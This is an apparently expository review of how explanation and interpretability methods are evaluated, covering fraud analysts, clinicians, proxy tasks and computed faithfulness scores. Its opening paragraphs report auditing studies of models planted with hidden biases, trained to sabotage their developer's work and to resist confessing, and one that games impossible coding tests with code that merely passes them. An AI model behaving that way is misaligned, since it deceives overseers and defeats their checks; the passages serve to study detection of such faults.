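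Sparse autoencoders separate a model's internal activity into labeled features, and how much they help can depend on the case. In one version of a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the auditor found the bias in 1 of 16 runs by chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder, it noticed features related to regulation, asked about AI policy and found the bias in 8 of 16 runs. However, it succeeded in 15 of 16 with each of two tools that only varied the prompts. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that merely passed the tests. The sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the format of such problems, but the auditor asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

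Every one of the 56 models had a planted behaviour, and the auditor wasn't penalised for wrong guesses, so these success rates don't measure false alarms. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Anthropic's Claude to sabotage the company's work and added two harmless versions that could be wrongly flagged. An AI agent held about 2,100 test conversations with the models, and one human researcher then had two hours to decide which were saboteurs.

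The researcher classified all five correctly, which someone tossing a coin for each would do once in 32 attempts. The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. He found the evidence against the other two by reading the individual conversations that the agent had scored as most worrying. Neither he nor the agent looked inside the models, and the saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did.

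### Are planted faults too easy?

A planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the output. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training like theirs changes a small and readable part of a model. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that results from such tests might not transfer to real debugging, but still proposes a larger collection of planted faults.

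The AuditBench results show how much the planting method can matter. The researchers planted the same 14 behaviours using either invented documents describing the behaviour or sample conversations displaying it. They also used a weaker and a stronger form of training to stop the models from confessing. The table compares the auditor's average success using five interpretability tools to its success using chat alone.

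| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Effect of interpretability tools |
|---|---|
| Documents, weaker training against confession | +6.7 points |
| Conversations, weaker training | About zero |
| Documents, stronger training | −3.5 points |
| Conversations, stronger training | −3.8 points |

A researcher would have concluded that the tools help if they had planted faults using only the first method, and that the tools do harm if they had used only the last. Nobody knows which method produces faults most like natural ones. A planted fault can be harder to find than a natural one, because planting can include training the classifier to hide the fault.

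Researchers usually justify planting faults in a model by saying that natural faults seldom come with a known answer. Adebayo and colleagues mention a real model that detected hip fractures partly by which scanner had taken the image. Once someone has discovered such a fault, researchers can use it in a test, but they can't count the faults that nobody has found. This is a good reason to plant faults. Planting them also makes failures more informative than successes, because people who can't find an exaggerated fault with a tool's help will probably struggle with a subtle one. Casper and colleagues are more cautious and say it is unclear how strongly a failure on their trojans counts against a tool.

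Researchers can also get known answers for some natural faults by testing what causes them. In *Would this change your answer?*, an AI agent searched language models' replies for odd behaviour, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names were evidently causing it.

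The researchers then asked another AI, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether particular edits would change a behaviour. It did no better with any of three interpretability tools than with the conversation alone, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave similar results. All three kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests with planted faults. The researchers suggest that a planted fault often shows up in a model's internal activity as an idea that appears nowhere in the prompt, which lets an auditor spot it. The cause of a natural fault is usually something in the prompt itself. The tools' output tended to mention both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. One tool's output explicitly said that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

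This is the best evidence that success with planted faults may not carry over to other faults, but it has limits. The predictor was an AI, and it judged causes that someone else had suggested, whereas a developer might use the tools to come up with causes. But the researchers looked at four published cases where tools were used that way, and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Their method also covers only faults that an edit to the prompt can expose, and a developer who can make the edit doesn't need the tool. Developers most want interpretability tools for questions that no such edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test.

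## Do explanations help professionals in their own work?

Most tests of explanations use students or crowd workers and a task invented for the experiment. A few researchers have instead tested fraud analysts, doctors and ward managers on tasks close to their normal work. These professionals often liked the explanations or felt more confident with them, but their decisions were rarely measurably better than when they saw only the AI's answer. Two recent medical experiments did find better diagnoses, though in both the explanations may not have been the cause.

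### What changes at work

If the hotel chain tested marked words on its own complaints staff, Doshi-Velez and Kim would call this application-grounded evaluation. The staff already know what an unhappy guest sounds like, so they may need the marks less than a crowd worker would. They would also see good and bad reviews in their real proportions, perhaps nine to one. Some mistakes would matter more to the chain than others, since missing a report of a gas leak is much worse than sending a compliment to the complaints desk.

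Even a study in a realistic setting needs to compare a model with explanations against the same model without them. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a study by Lundberg and colleagues, in which five anaesthetists used records of past operations to judge whether patients were at risk of low blood oxygen. The anaesthetists did better with a model and SHAP explanations than with neither. Nobody tested them with the model alone, so the explanations may have added nothing.

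### Fraud analysts and a puzzling result

An online retailer uses a model to score each order for its risk of fraud. The system approves low-risk orders and rejects high-risk ones automatically, and human analysts review the orders in between. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) asked three professional fraud analysts to approve or decline past orders from this middle group.

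The analysts first worked with only the details of each order, then also with the model's score, and finally with an explanation too. Each explanation listed six features of the order, in red if they raised the score and green if they lowered it. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a program that implements the Saabas method.

| What the analysts saw | Orders | Accuracy | Average time |
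|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 200 | 62.0% | 59.5 s |
| Details and score | 200 | 51.0% | 44.6 s |
| Details, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 50.3 s |
| Details, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 45.7 s |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 43.0 s |

Half of the orders were fraudulent, so random guessing would have been about 50% accurate. On these figures, seeing the score made the analysts faster but lowered their accuracy to barely above chance. Adding explanations restored some of the lost accuracy.

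The evidence for this is weak. Each row of the table covers 200 or 300 orders, so each accuracy figure could easily be off by 6 or 7 points. The drop from 62% to 51% counted as significant only because the researchers accepted a 10% risk of a false positive instead of the usual 5%, and the gains from explanations were not significant even by that standard. The analysts also went through the stages in a fixed order, so practice may explain some of the extra speed.

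### The same analysts again

Amarasinghe and colleagues returned to the same retailer, analysts and explanation methods, but changed the experiment:

- 15% of the orders were fraudulent, which is the real rate among orders that analysts review.
- Analysts could pass a doubtful order to a senior colleague, as they can at work.
- Each condition had 500 orders.
- Two conditions used placebo explanations. One listed random features, and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of the customer's IP address.
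- The researchers measured lost revenue as well as accuracy.

They call the revenue measure percent dollar regret:

PDR = Σ [ 1(genuine order blocked) · (β + δλ) + 1(fraud approved) · α ] · v / Σ 1(genuine order) · (1 + λ) · v

Here v is the value of the order, and λ is the customer's expected future business as a multiple of v. If an analyst blocks a genuine order, β is the chance of losing the sale and δ the chance of losing the future business. The cost of approving a fraud, α, is also a multiple of v and covers the lost goods, the card company's fees and the risk of attracting more fraud. After looking at the retailer's data and talking to the analysts, the researchers set λ at 3, β at 0.5, δ at 0.1 and α at 3. Blocking a genuine $100 order therefore costs $80, and approving a fraudulent one costs $300.

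| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost (PDR) | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 s |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 s |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67.3 s |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 65.6 s |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 57.7 s |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56.3 s |
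| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62.2 s |

This time the score alone made analysts more accurate and saved them 28 seconds per order. About 22 of those seconds came from referring fewer orders to a senior colleague, since the researchers counted each referral as ten minutes. Lost revenue barely changed, because the score mainly reduced the number of genuine orders that analysts blocked, and blocking a genuine order costs less than approving a fraudulent one.

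Adding explanations to the score did not significantly change accuracy or lost revenue. SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower, and the placebos did about as well as the real explanations. The analysts nevertheless said they were sure of their decision more often with a real explanation, for 27% to 36% of orders, compared with 24% with the score alone.

### Why the two studies differ

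The studies conflict less than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest. Jesus and colleagues reported that explanations did not produce a statistically significant gain in accuracy over the score alone, but Amarasinghe and colleagues cite their study as finding a significant gain.

The choice of measure matters. In the second study, analysts were most accurate with LIME but also lost the most revenue with it. Approving every order would have been 85% accurate, better than the analysts in any condition, but would have caught no fraud. It would also have lost about 13% of revenue if genuine and fraudulent orders had the same average value.

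The ranking also depends on the share of fraud in the sample. Suppose only 15% of the orders in the first study had been fraudulent, and the analysts had still caught the same proportion of frauds and blocked the same proportion of genuine orders. Their accuracy would have been about 77% with the details alone, 72% with the score, and 78% to 80% with explanations. Analysts would then have been more accurate with explanations than with the details alone.

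But this arithmetic can't explain why the score hurt accuracy in one study and helped in the other. At the second study's rates, an even mix of orders would give an accuracy of about 65% with the details alone, 69% with the score, and 64% to 65% with the real explanations, so the score would still have helped. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts expected less fraud than the first study gave them, which may have made their judgements less accurate. The first study's result for the score, based on 200 orders, may also have been unusually bad by chance. So many features of the experiment changed at once that nobody can tell which of these reasons is right.

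The second study is better evidence, but with only about 75 frauds in each condition, it can't rule out that explanations affected decisions. Analysts caught 49% of the frauds with the score and 38% with SHAP, a difference of about eight fraudulent orders. That could be chance, or the explanations could have made analysts miss more fraud.

The slowdown may not persist either. At least one analyst took care to check the explanations against the order, which might not happen on an ordinary working day. In the experiment, unlike at work, analysts did not hear about their mistakes, so they had little chance to learn when an explanation was worth reading.

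### Students in place of professionals

Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, studied a similar task: deciding whether a model's alert is correct. One of the researchers worked at the Dutch bank Rabobank, but the participants were students and the alerts were unrelated to banking.

In the second of two experiments, 57 people, mostly graduate and PhD students in computer or data science, judged whether a model's predictions had classified pupils correctly in a set of school maths results. Only some of the predictions came with SHAP values. The estimated effect of SHAP was 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.71 to 0.96, so the researchers detected no effect on the participants' accuracy.

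These numbers are on a logarithmic scale for the odds of a right answer. If someone would be right 60% of the time without SHAP, the estimate implies they would be right 63% of the time with it, and the ends of the interval imply 42% and 80%. "No significant difference" here means only that the experiment was too imprecise to tell whether SHAP is very helpful, useless or very harmful.

In their first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged alerts about people's incomes and were right 59% of the time without SHAP and 61% with it. This experiment supports a stronger conclusion, because a statistical test indicated that the true difference was smaller than 5 percentage points in either direction. However, the students saw each case first without SHAP and then with it, so some may have kept their first answer.

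SHAP did influence what the students thought about. For one pupil in the second experiment, 11 of the 29 people who saw SHAP values mentioned the number of absences in their reasoning, compared with 2 of the 20 who didn't see them. The result could be different at a bank, where a fraud analyst might notice such a clue without help or know better what to do with it.

### Doctors and diagnoses

Healthcare researchers often test explanations on the intended users, but less often measure those users' decisions. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) reviews 82 studies in which people assessed explanations of a working AI model. Participants in 75 of them had medical training. Only 23 studies covered how well participants did the task with the system, while 29 covered trust. Of the 41 purely quantitative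 studies, 21 had 16 or fewer participants.

The reviewed studies also differ on who benefits. In one, more experienced participants gained more from AI with explanations than from AI alone, and the least experienced declined the most. Another found no significant difference between experience levels.

Medical images suit accuracy tests because researchers can choose cases with a known diagnosis. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, rates only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI and 87.7% with its predictions. Adding heatmaps raised this to 88.5%, but the further improvement was not significant.

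*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which dermatologists were slightly more accurate when the AI explained its diagnoses. The 76 participants looked at 16 magnified photographs of skin and decided whether each showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The explanations named the visual signs that dermatologists use and marked where they appeared. Average accuracy across melanomas and moles was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with the explanation added.

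That is a gain of less than half a photograph per dermatologist, and 20 of the 76 did worse with explanations. The result was statistically significant, but the dermatologists diagnosed every photograph with the plain AI before seeing the same photographs with explanations. As in the husky and wolf experiment, a second look alone may have improved some answers.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by randomly assigning 101 US radiologists to separate groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and a scan. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses with short reasons, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

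Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were right more often than those who saw only its diagnosis (a difference of 7.2 percentage points, 95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). But GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, in 80% of cases compared with 75%. That is only one more of the 20 cases, but the better advice could account for much of the difference in the radiologists' accuracy.

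Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the explanation format from the effect of GPT-4 being right or wrong. They first looked only at cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. In those cases, the radiologists' accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with the bare diagnosis, but the effect of the reasoning was not significant. In a second analysis, which used all the cases and adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, the radiologists still did better with the reasoning. The reasoning may well have helped, but the size of the benefit is unclear.

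The researchers' view that the reasoning helped radiologists catch GPT-4's mistakes has less support. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists accepted the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the standard output. In such cases, they accepted the first diagnosis on the list of five 80% of the time.

### Nurses and shift plans

Some professional decisions have no correct answer to check them against. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that forecasts how many nurses a ward will need and suggests changes to the shift plan, such as giving someone a day off. The participants were 16 staff at one hospital, 12 of them ward managers or their assistants.

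Each participant considered six suggestions with a short explanation, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without. On average, they accepted 4.50 of the suggestions with explanations and 4.44 of those without. Their confidence was also nearly the same, at 5.75 and 5.69 out of 7. Yet in interviews, 11 people called the explanations meaningful and useful, and five said they were more willing to act on the suggestions because of them. Three people hadn't noticed the explanations at all.

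Eye-tracking glasses did show that, with explanations, participants spent a larger share of their viewing time on the suggestions and a smaller share on the shift plan (65%, compared with 73% without them). Rollwagen and colleagues think the explanations reassured people and partly replaced their own checking. That is possible, but participants still looked at the plan for an average of 104 seconds, and someone who knows the reason for a change may need less time to check it.

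The number of accepted suggestions is also a poor measure of the quality of the decisions. If explanations had led a manager to accept one more good suggestion and reject one more bad one, the total would have stayed the same. To judge the decisions, the researchers would have needed to score each suggestion, perhaps by comparing the resulting plan with the staff the ward turned out to need. They couldn't make that comparison because they had adapted the plan from a real one for an imaginary ward of 22 nurses.

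### Relevance and its costs

A company that wants to know whether explanations will help its staff can learn more from a test like the fraud studies than from a larger one with crowd workers. But suitable participants are scarce. Only three fraud analysts were available for that job, so Amarasinghe and colleagues divided the orders rather than the analysts among the conditions. With thousands of orders, researchers can measure how those three analysts respond to explanations, but not how other analysts would.

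Even when an AI system is already in use, its explanations may get only a small test. Zhongshan Hospital in China began using a system that recommends insulin doses in December 2022. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) tested the system's explanations on eight clinicians, using the records of forty patients.

One reason is that these studies take up professionals' time. Chen and Talwalkar, who both worked on the second fraud study, recall in *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) that the analysts had to take time away from their normal work to participate. They recommend using less demanding tests to narrow down the candidates before asking professionals to try the best ones.

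The results are also hard to apply to other workplaces, because they depend on local costs. If every order had the same value, the original retailer would lose about 9.7% of revenue with LIME and 9.1% with the score alone. Suppose another shop's customers were less loyal, so that blocking a genuine order had a 50% chance of losing the customer's future business instead of 10%. Blocking a genuine $100 order would then cost the shop $200. If its analysts made the same decisions, the shop would lose about 12.1% of revenue with LIME and 12.7% with the score alone, so LIME would be the better choice there.

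Testing a system in daily use involves real consequences, but often lacks a clean comparison. Rollwagen and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Shia and colleagues of a system that scheduled 156 nurses and used SHAP to explain its workload forecasts. Scheduling took much less time and produced fewer errors than before, and nurses who engaged more with the explanations were more satisfied. But the hospital introduced the forecasts, the automatic scheduling and the explanations together, so the explanations may not have contributed to the improvement.

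## Do ratings and simple tests predict real usefulness?

Ratings and other simple tests are a sensible way to choose which explanations to try on professionals only if the explanations that do well in them also tend to help at work. Researchers have checked parts of this assumption by comparing ratings with performance, simplified tasks with realistic ones, and computed scores with what people can do. The links are mostly weak, and some change direction from one task to another. Part of the weakness comes from crude measurement, so these studies are a better reason to distrust the simple tests than to dismiss them.

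### The same AI in two tasks

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a proxy task with a more realistic one. Both used 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of each meal. The AI was right 75% of the time. For half the meals, it explained its judgement with four photographs of similar meals, and for the other half with a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

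In the proxy task, 183 people learned the true fat content of each meal and predicted what the AI would decide. In the realistic task, 102 people made their own judgments about the meals. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answers with explanations, 19 saw only the answers, and 18 had no AI.

| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| Proxy task: predicted the AI correctly | 64% | 64% |
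| Realistic task: preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| Realistic task: right when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Realistic task: right when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

In the proxy task, the researchers asked people which AI they would rather use if they had to judge the fat content of meals. Most chose the one that showed similar meals, but most of the people who actually judged meals chose the one that listed ingredients.

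People in the realistic task also tended to trust the ingredient lists more and find them more helpful, yet they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with them. A designer who followed these opinions would have picked the explanation that produced more overreliance. In the proxy task, people happened to prefer the explanation that was better for catching mistakes.

The proxy task's accuracy scores were less misleading than the paper's title suggests. They showed no difference between the two kinds of explanation, and overall accuracy in the realistic task did not differ significantly either (about 74% with similar meals and 73% with ingredient lists). But the proxy scores did not reveal the difference that appeared when the AI was wrong. How much that difference matters depends on how often the AI is right. If acceptance patterns stayed the same, ingredient lists would give higher overall accuracy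 with any AI that was right more than about 83% of the time, although this figure relies on the small, non-significant gap between 78% and 81%.

Buçinca and colleagues think effort explains the reversal. People in the proxy task had to study the explanations to predict the AI's answer, and they found the ingredient lists more demanding than the similar meals. In the realistic task, people could skip a demanding explanation and accept the AI's answer. When 11 people did the realistic task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar meals, as in the proxy task. Talking may have made them think harder about the explanations.

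That account is plausible but not well tested. The 11 were mainly graduate students, who may have different preferences from Mechanical Turk workers. The two tasks also gave people different information, since only the proxy task showed the true fat content and only the realistic one showed the AI's answer. The reversal itself is better supported, because the researchers repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

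### Ratings and right answers

Hase and Bansal tested how well people predict a model's outputs and asked them to rate each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the reasons for the output. They then checked whether people predicted more accurately after seeing explanations they had rated highly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval). For census records, the interval was −2.6 to +5.3.

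Both ranges include zero, so Hase and Bansal found no evidence that ratings predict helpfulness. But the ranges also include effects large enough to matter in practice. If each extra point on the rating scale went with 5 percentage points more accuracy, people would be about 15 percentage points more accurate with an explanation they rated 6 than with one they rated 3. Hase and Bansal say they haven't shown that there is no association.

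The average ratings for each method don't clearly predict usefulness either. On census records, LIME had the highest rating (5.36) and the largest gain in accuracy. The prototype method had the lowest rating on the same data (4.20), but across both kinds of data it had the largest gain in accuracy on altered inputs.

In Shymanski and colleagues' study of when to claim a pension, ratings had some predictive value. People who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to make smaller errors later (correlation −0.32), as did people who were more satisfied with the practice section (−0.39). Satisfaction with the AI agent was almost unrelated to error (−0.07), which is another reason to ask people about the explanation instead of the whole system.

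These correlations compare people, but a designer usually wants to compare explanations. Someone who is good at the task may enjoy the practice and do well afterwards whichever explanation they see. This would produce a correlation even if the ratings were useless for choosing between two explanations. In Palod and colleagues' study of exam problems, people accepted the most wrong answers when they saw the explanations they rated most helpful, though the differences in acceptance were small.

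### Faithfulness and understanding

Developers often assume that a more faithful explanation will help people understand the model better. Baer and colleagues invented an AI and its explanations so that they could control faithfulness exactly.

Their 200 participants looked at wavy curves that an imaginary AI had sorted into two classes. One part of each curve determined its class: a peak meant class A and a valley meant class B. The rest of the curve had random peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed the explanation, a coloured highlight, to find the part that mattered. The highlight matched that part exactly for one group. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted it sideways so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of that part.

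Participants practised predicting the AI's answers for 20 curves, seeing its answer after each prediction. They then predicted its answers for 20 more curves without feedback. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Afterwards, they described the pattern they thought the AI was using.

| Overlap with the true region | Correct predictions | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
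| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Faithfulness clearly affected performance. People whose highlights had a 70% overlap did 14.6 percentage points worse than people with perfect highlights (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 22.2). They did little better than chance, even though the highlight still covered most of the peak or valley. The effect of a smaller error is uncertain. People with an 85% overlap did 6.6 points worse than those with perfect highlights, but the true difference could be anything from 14.8 points worse to 1.7 points better.

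Baer and colleagues suggest there is a threshold, because reducing the overlap from 70% to 55% made little further difference. A simpler explanation is that accuracy at 70% was already close to chance, so it had almost no room to fall. A steady decline to chance would produce much the same figures.

Even with perfectly faithful highlights, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers correctly. Twelve of those 23 named the right pattern, nine named a wrong one and two named none. Some of the other 11 may have learned to use the highlights without knowing what the AI was doing. Others may have known the pattern but struggled to describe it, because abstract curves are hard to put into words. A wrong description is therefore only weak evidence of misunderstanding.

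Participants also rated the explanations on five statements adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. With perfect highlights, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% overlap, 40% still agreed, although hardly anyone in that group could predict its answers well. The five ratings correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83) but only weakly with accuracy (at most 0.24). People who rated the explanation highly on one statement tended to rate it highly on the others, whether or not they had learned anything from it.

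### Computed scores and human performance

For a real model, developers have to estimate an explanation's quality with a formula. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested three popular formulas for scoring heatmaps. Its 320 lay participants looked at photographs with a classifier's label and confidence, and judged whether the label was right. Some also saw a heatmap made by either Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small region that best supports the classifier's answer.

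All three formulas compare the heatmap with a box that a person has drawn around the object. One, called the Pointing Game, checks whether the hottest point lies inside the box. Another, intersection over union, measures how well the two areas match:

IoU = area in both the heatmap and the box / area in either

The third counts a heatmap as correct if a box drawn around its highlighted area has an IoU above 0.5 with the human one.

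For Grad-CAM heatmaps of everyday objects and animals, these scores correlated at 0.15 to 0.22 with how often people judged the label correctly. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation between photographs. For Extremal Perturbation, and for both methods on photographs of dog breeds, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

People often judged correctly even when the heatmap missed the object, presumably because they could recognise it without help. The formulas also give a heatmap a higher score for marking the object, even if the classifier relied on something else. The result is therefore evidence against these particular scores, but we can learn little from it about whether faithfulness helps people.

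Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested the Deletion score, a common measure of faithfulness based on how fast the classifier's confidence falls as the highlighted pixels disappear. The researchers compared this score with how well people learned to predict the classifier:

utility = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

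A utility of 1.2 means that people who trained with explanations were right 20% more often than people who trained without them. Participants studied 15 photographs in three batches, and after each batch they predicted the classifier's output for seven new photographs without heatmaps. The study covered three classifiers: one that told huskies from wolves by the background, one that identified families of leaves, and one that often confused two species of fox. About 30 people took part in each condition. The table gives the utility of three of the six methods and of a control heatmap that marked eye-catching areas without using the classifier.

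| | Wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Deletion scores had a weak and possibly negative relationship with utility. In the wolf and leaf tasks, the least useful methods were among the most faithful by this measure. Colin and colleagues call this alarming for the field, but they compared only six methods in each task. The methods also differed in how cluttered their heatmaps looked, so a faithful heatmap might have been less useful because it was harder to read. Simpler heatmaps were more useful in the wolf task.

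The table also shows that a test on one task may reveal little about another. Grad-CAM was the best method for the wolves and Saliency tied for last, but Saliency tied for first on the leaves. No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows where to look but not what to look for. Knowing that the classifier used the snow is enough to predict its answers, but knowing that it used a fox's ears is not, because both species have similar ears. Consistent with this, heatmaps helped less when the parts they highlighted looked alike in both classes. The explanation is sensible, but three tasks are too few to establish it.

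In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025), ratings, human performance and computed scores led to different conclusions about the same heatmaps. The 166 participants were graduates in computing and related subjects. Each saw heatmaps from one of three methods: LIME, Grad-CAM or Guided Backpropagation, which tends to pick out edges. They then estimated how accurate a classifier was on 12 kinds of object. Satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the groups. People with Grad-CAM made the best estimates, missing the true accuracy by 18 percentage points on average, compared with 20 for Guided Backpropagation and 21 for LIME. But Guided Backpropagation came first on four of the seven computed scores.

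Kares and colleagues also checked whether people made better estimates when the heatmaps they saw had better scores. Of 21 comparisons, 12 were statistically significant, but in seven of those, better scores accompanied worse estimates. Their analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between the 12 kinds of object. If the classifier's accuracy on one kind of object was hard to guess, any score that happened to be high for that kind would seem to make estimates worse.

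### Are the measures or the studies at fault?

A weak correlation can mean that two things are unrelated, or that a study measured one of them badly. Only about two people viewed each photograph and heatmap in Nguyen and colleagues' study. With two viewers, the accuracy for a photograph can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and much of the variation between photographs will be luck. Even an excellent score could not have correlated strongly with accuracy measured this way.

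The same problem affects some of Baer and colleagues' correlations between ratings and accuracy. If everyone guessed on 20 curves, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 13.1 points in the group with 70% overlap and 12.5 points in the group with 55%. Most of the differences between people in those groups were therefore luck, which no rating could have predicted. At 85% overlap the standard deviation was 17.9 points, so people did differ in how well they predicted, yet most of the ratings were still almost unrelated to accuracy.

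With perfect highlights, the ratings were somewhat informative, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.43. This supports the view that ratings look useless in many studies because the explanations were poor. People may be able to tell when a good explanation has taught them something. But each group had only about 50 people, so each correlation has a margin of error of nearly 0.3, and the difference from the other groups could partly be chance. Even a real difference would be of limited use to developers, who seldom know whether an explanation is faithful enough for its ratings to be informative.

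Baer and colleagues also object that the explanation methods compared in the earlier studies often had very similar scores. In Kares and colleagues' study, for example, Grad-CAM and LIME had Deletion scores of 0.1273 and 0.1277, so Deletion could hardly have predicted which would help people more. When Baer and colleagues created large differences in faithfulness, they found a large effect. A developer can reasonably reject a method that scores far below others on a sound measure of faithfulness, but a slightly higher score is a poor reason to expect that people will understand the model better.

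*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven computed scores with people's ratings of 85 counterfactual explanations. The researchers collected about 24 sets of ratings per explanation, from 167 people, so noise is less likely to account for the weak match between scores and ratings. Only one score, which measured whether the altered case resembled real examples of its new class, correlated significantly with overall ratings (0.31). Some correlations reversed between datasets. For instance, the variety of the features that an explanation changed correlated negatively with ratings in the mushroom dataset and positively in the obesity dataset. Combining several scores didn't reliably predict the ratings either.

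With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. Liedeker and colleagues argue that a score with a correlation below 0.3 would be of little practical use anyway, which is fair if the aim is to replace people's judgements with a formula.

Replacing people may not save much money. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one of their tasks at about $50, because each participant needed only five to eight minutes and earned $1.40. Professionals' time is far more expensive, but a developer can afford to test whether lay people can learn to predict a classifier.

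## Can language models stand in for human judges?

A language model can answer the questions in a user study within minutes and for very little money. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) ran a prediction test in 24,560 settings for about $7 in total. Colin and colleagues estimate that one such test with lay people costs about $50, so running them all with people would have cost about $1.2 million.

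Replacing human judges with a language model is only worthwhile if the explanations that help the model also help people. Researchers have found some agreement between models and people, mainly where one explanation is much better than another. But they have also found that a language model can score well without using the explanation at all.

The simulated users in the LIME study followed fixed rules. Newer substitutes are of three kinds:

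- A trained agent is a program that learns to answer a study's questions from the information participants would see.
- A prompted language model reads the explanations and predicts another model's outputs, or rates the explanations.
- A cognitive model imitates the steps of people's reasoning, with settings fitted to their answers.

### An agent trained for one task

Suppose the hotel chain wants to know whether LIME's scores would help its staff predict the review classifier's verdicts. A researcher could train a second program on reviews, LIME scores and verdicts, then test it on new reviews and their LIME scores. If the program predicts better with the scores than without them, the scores contain useful information. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) propose this method in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*.

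They compared their agents with people on three tasks. The first was forward simulation, for which they used the human results from Hase and Bansal's tests on census data. The second was judging whether raising one input would raise a model's output, and the third was detecting whether someone had filled in missing ages with the average. For the last two, they recruited 20 Mechanical Turk workers per condition.

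| Task | Information shown | Agent correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | No explanation | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Effect of raising an input | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Detect altered ages | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
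| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Predictions only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

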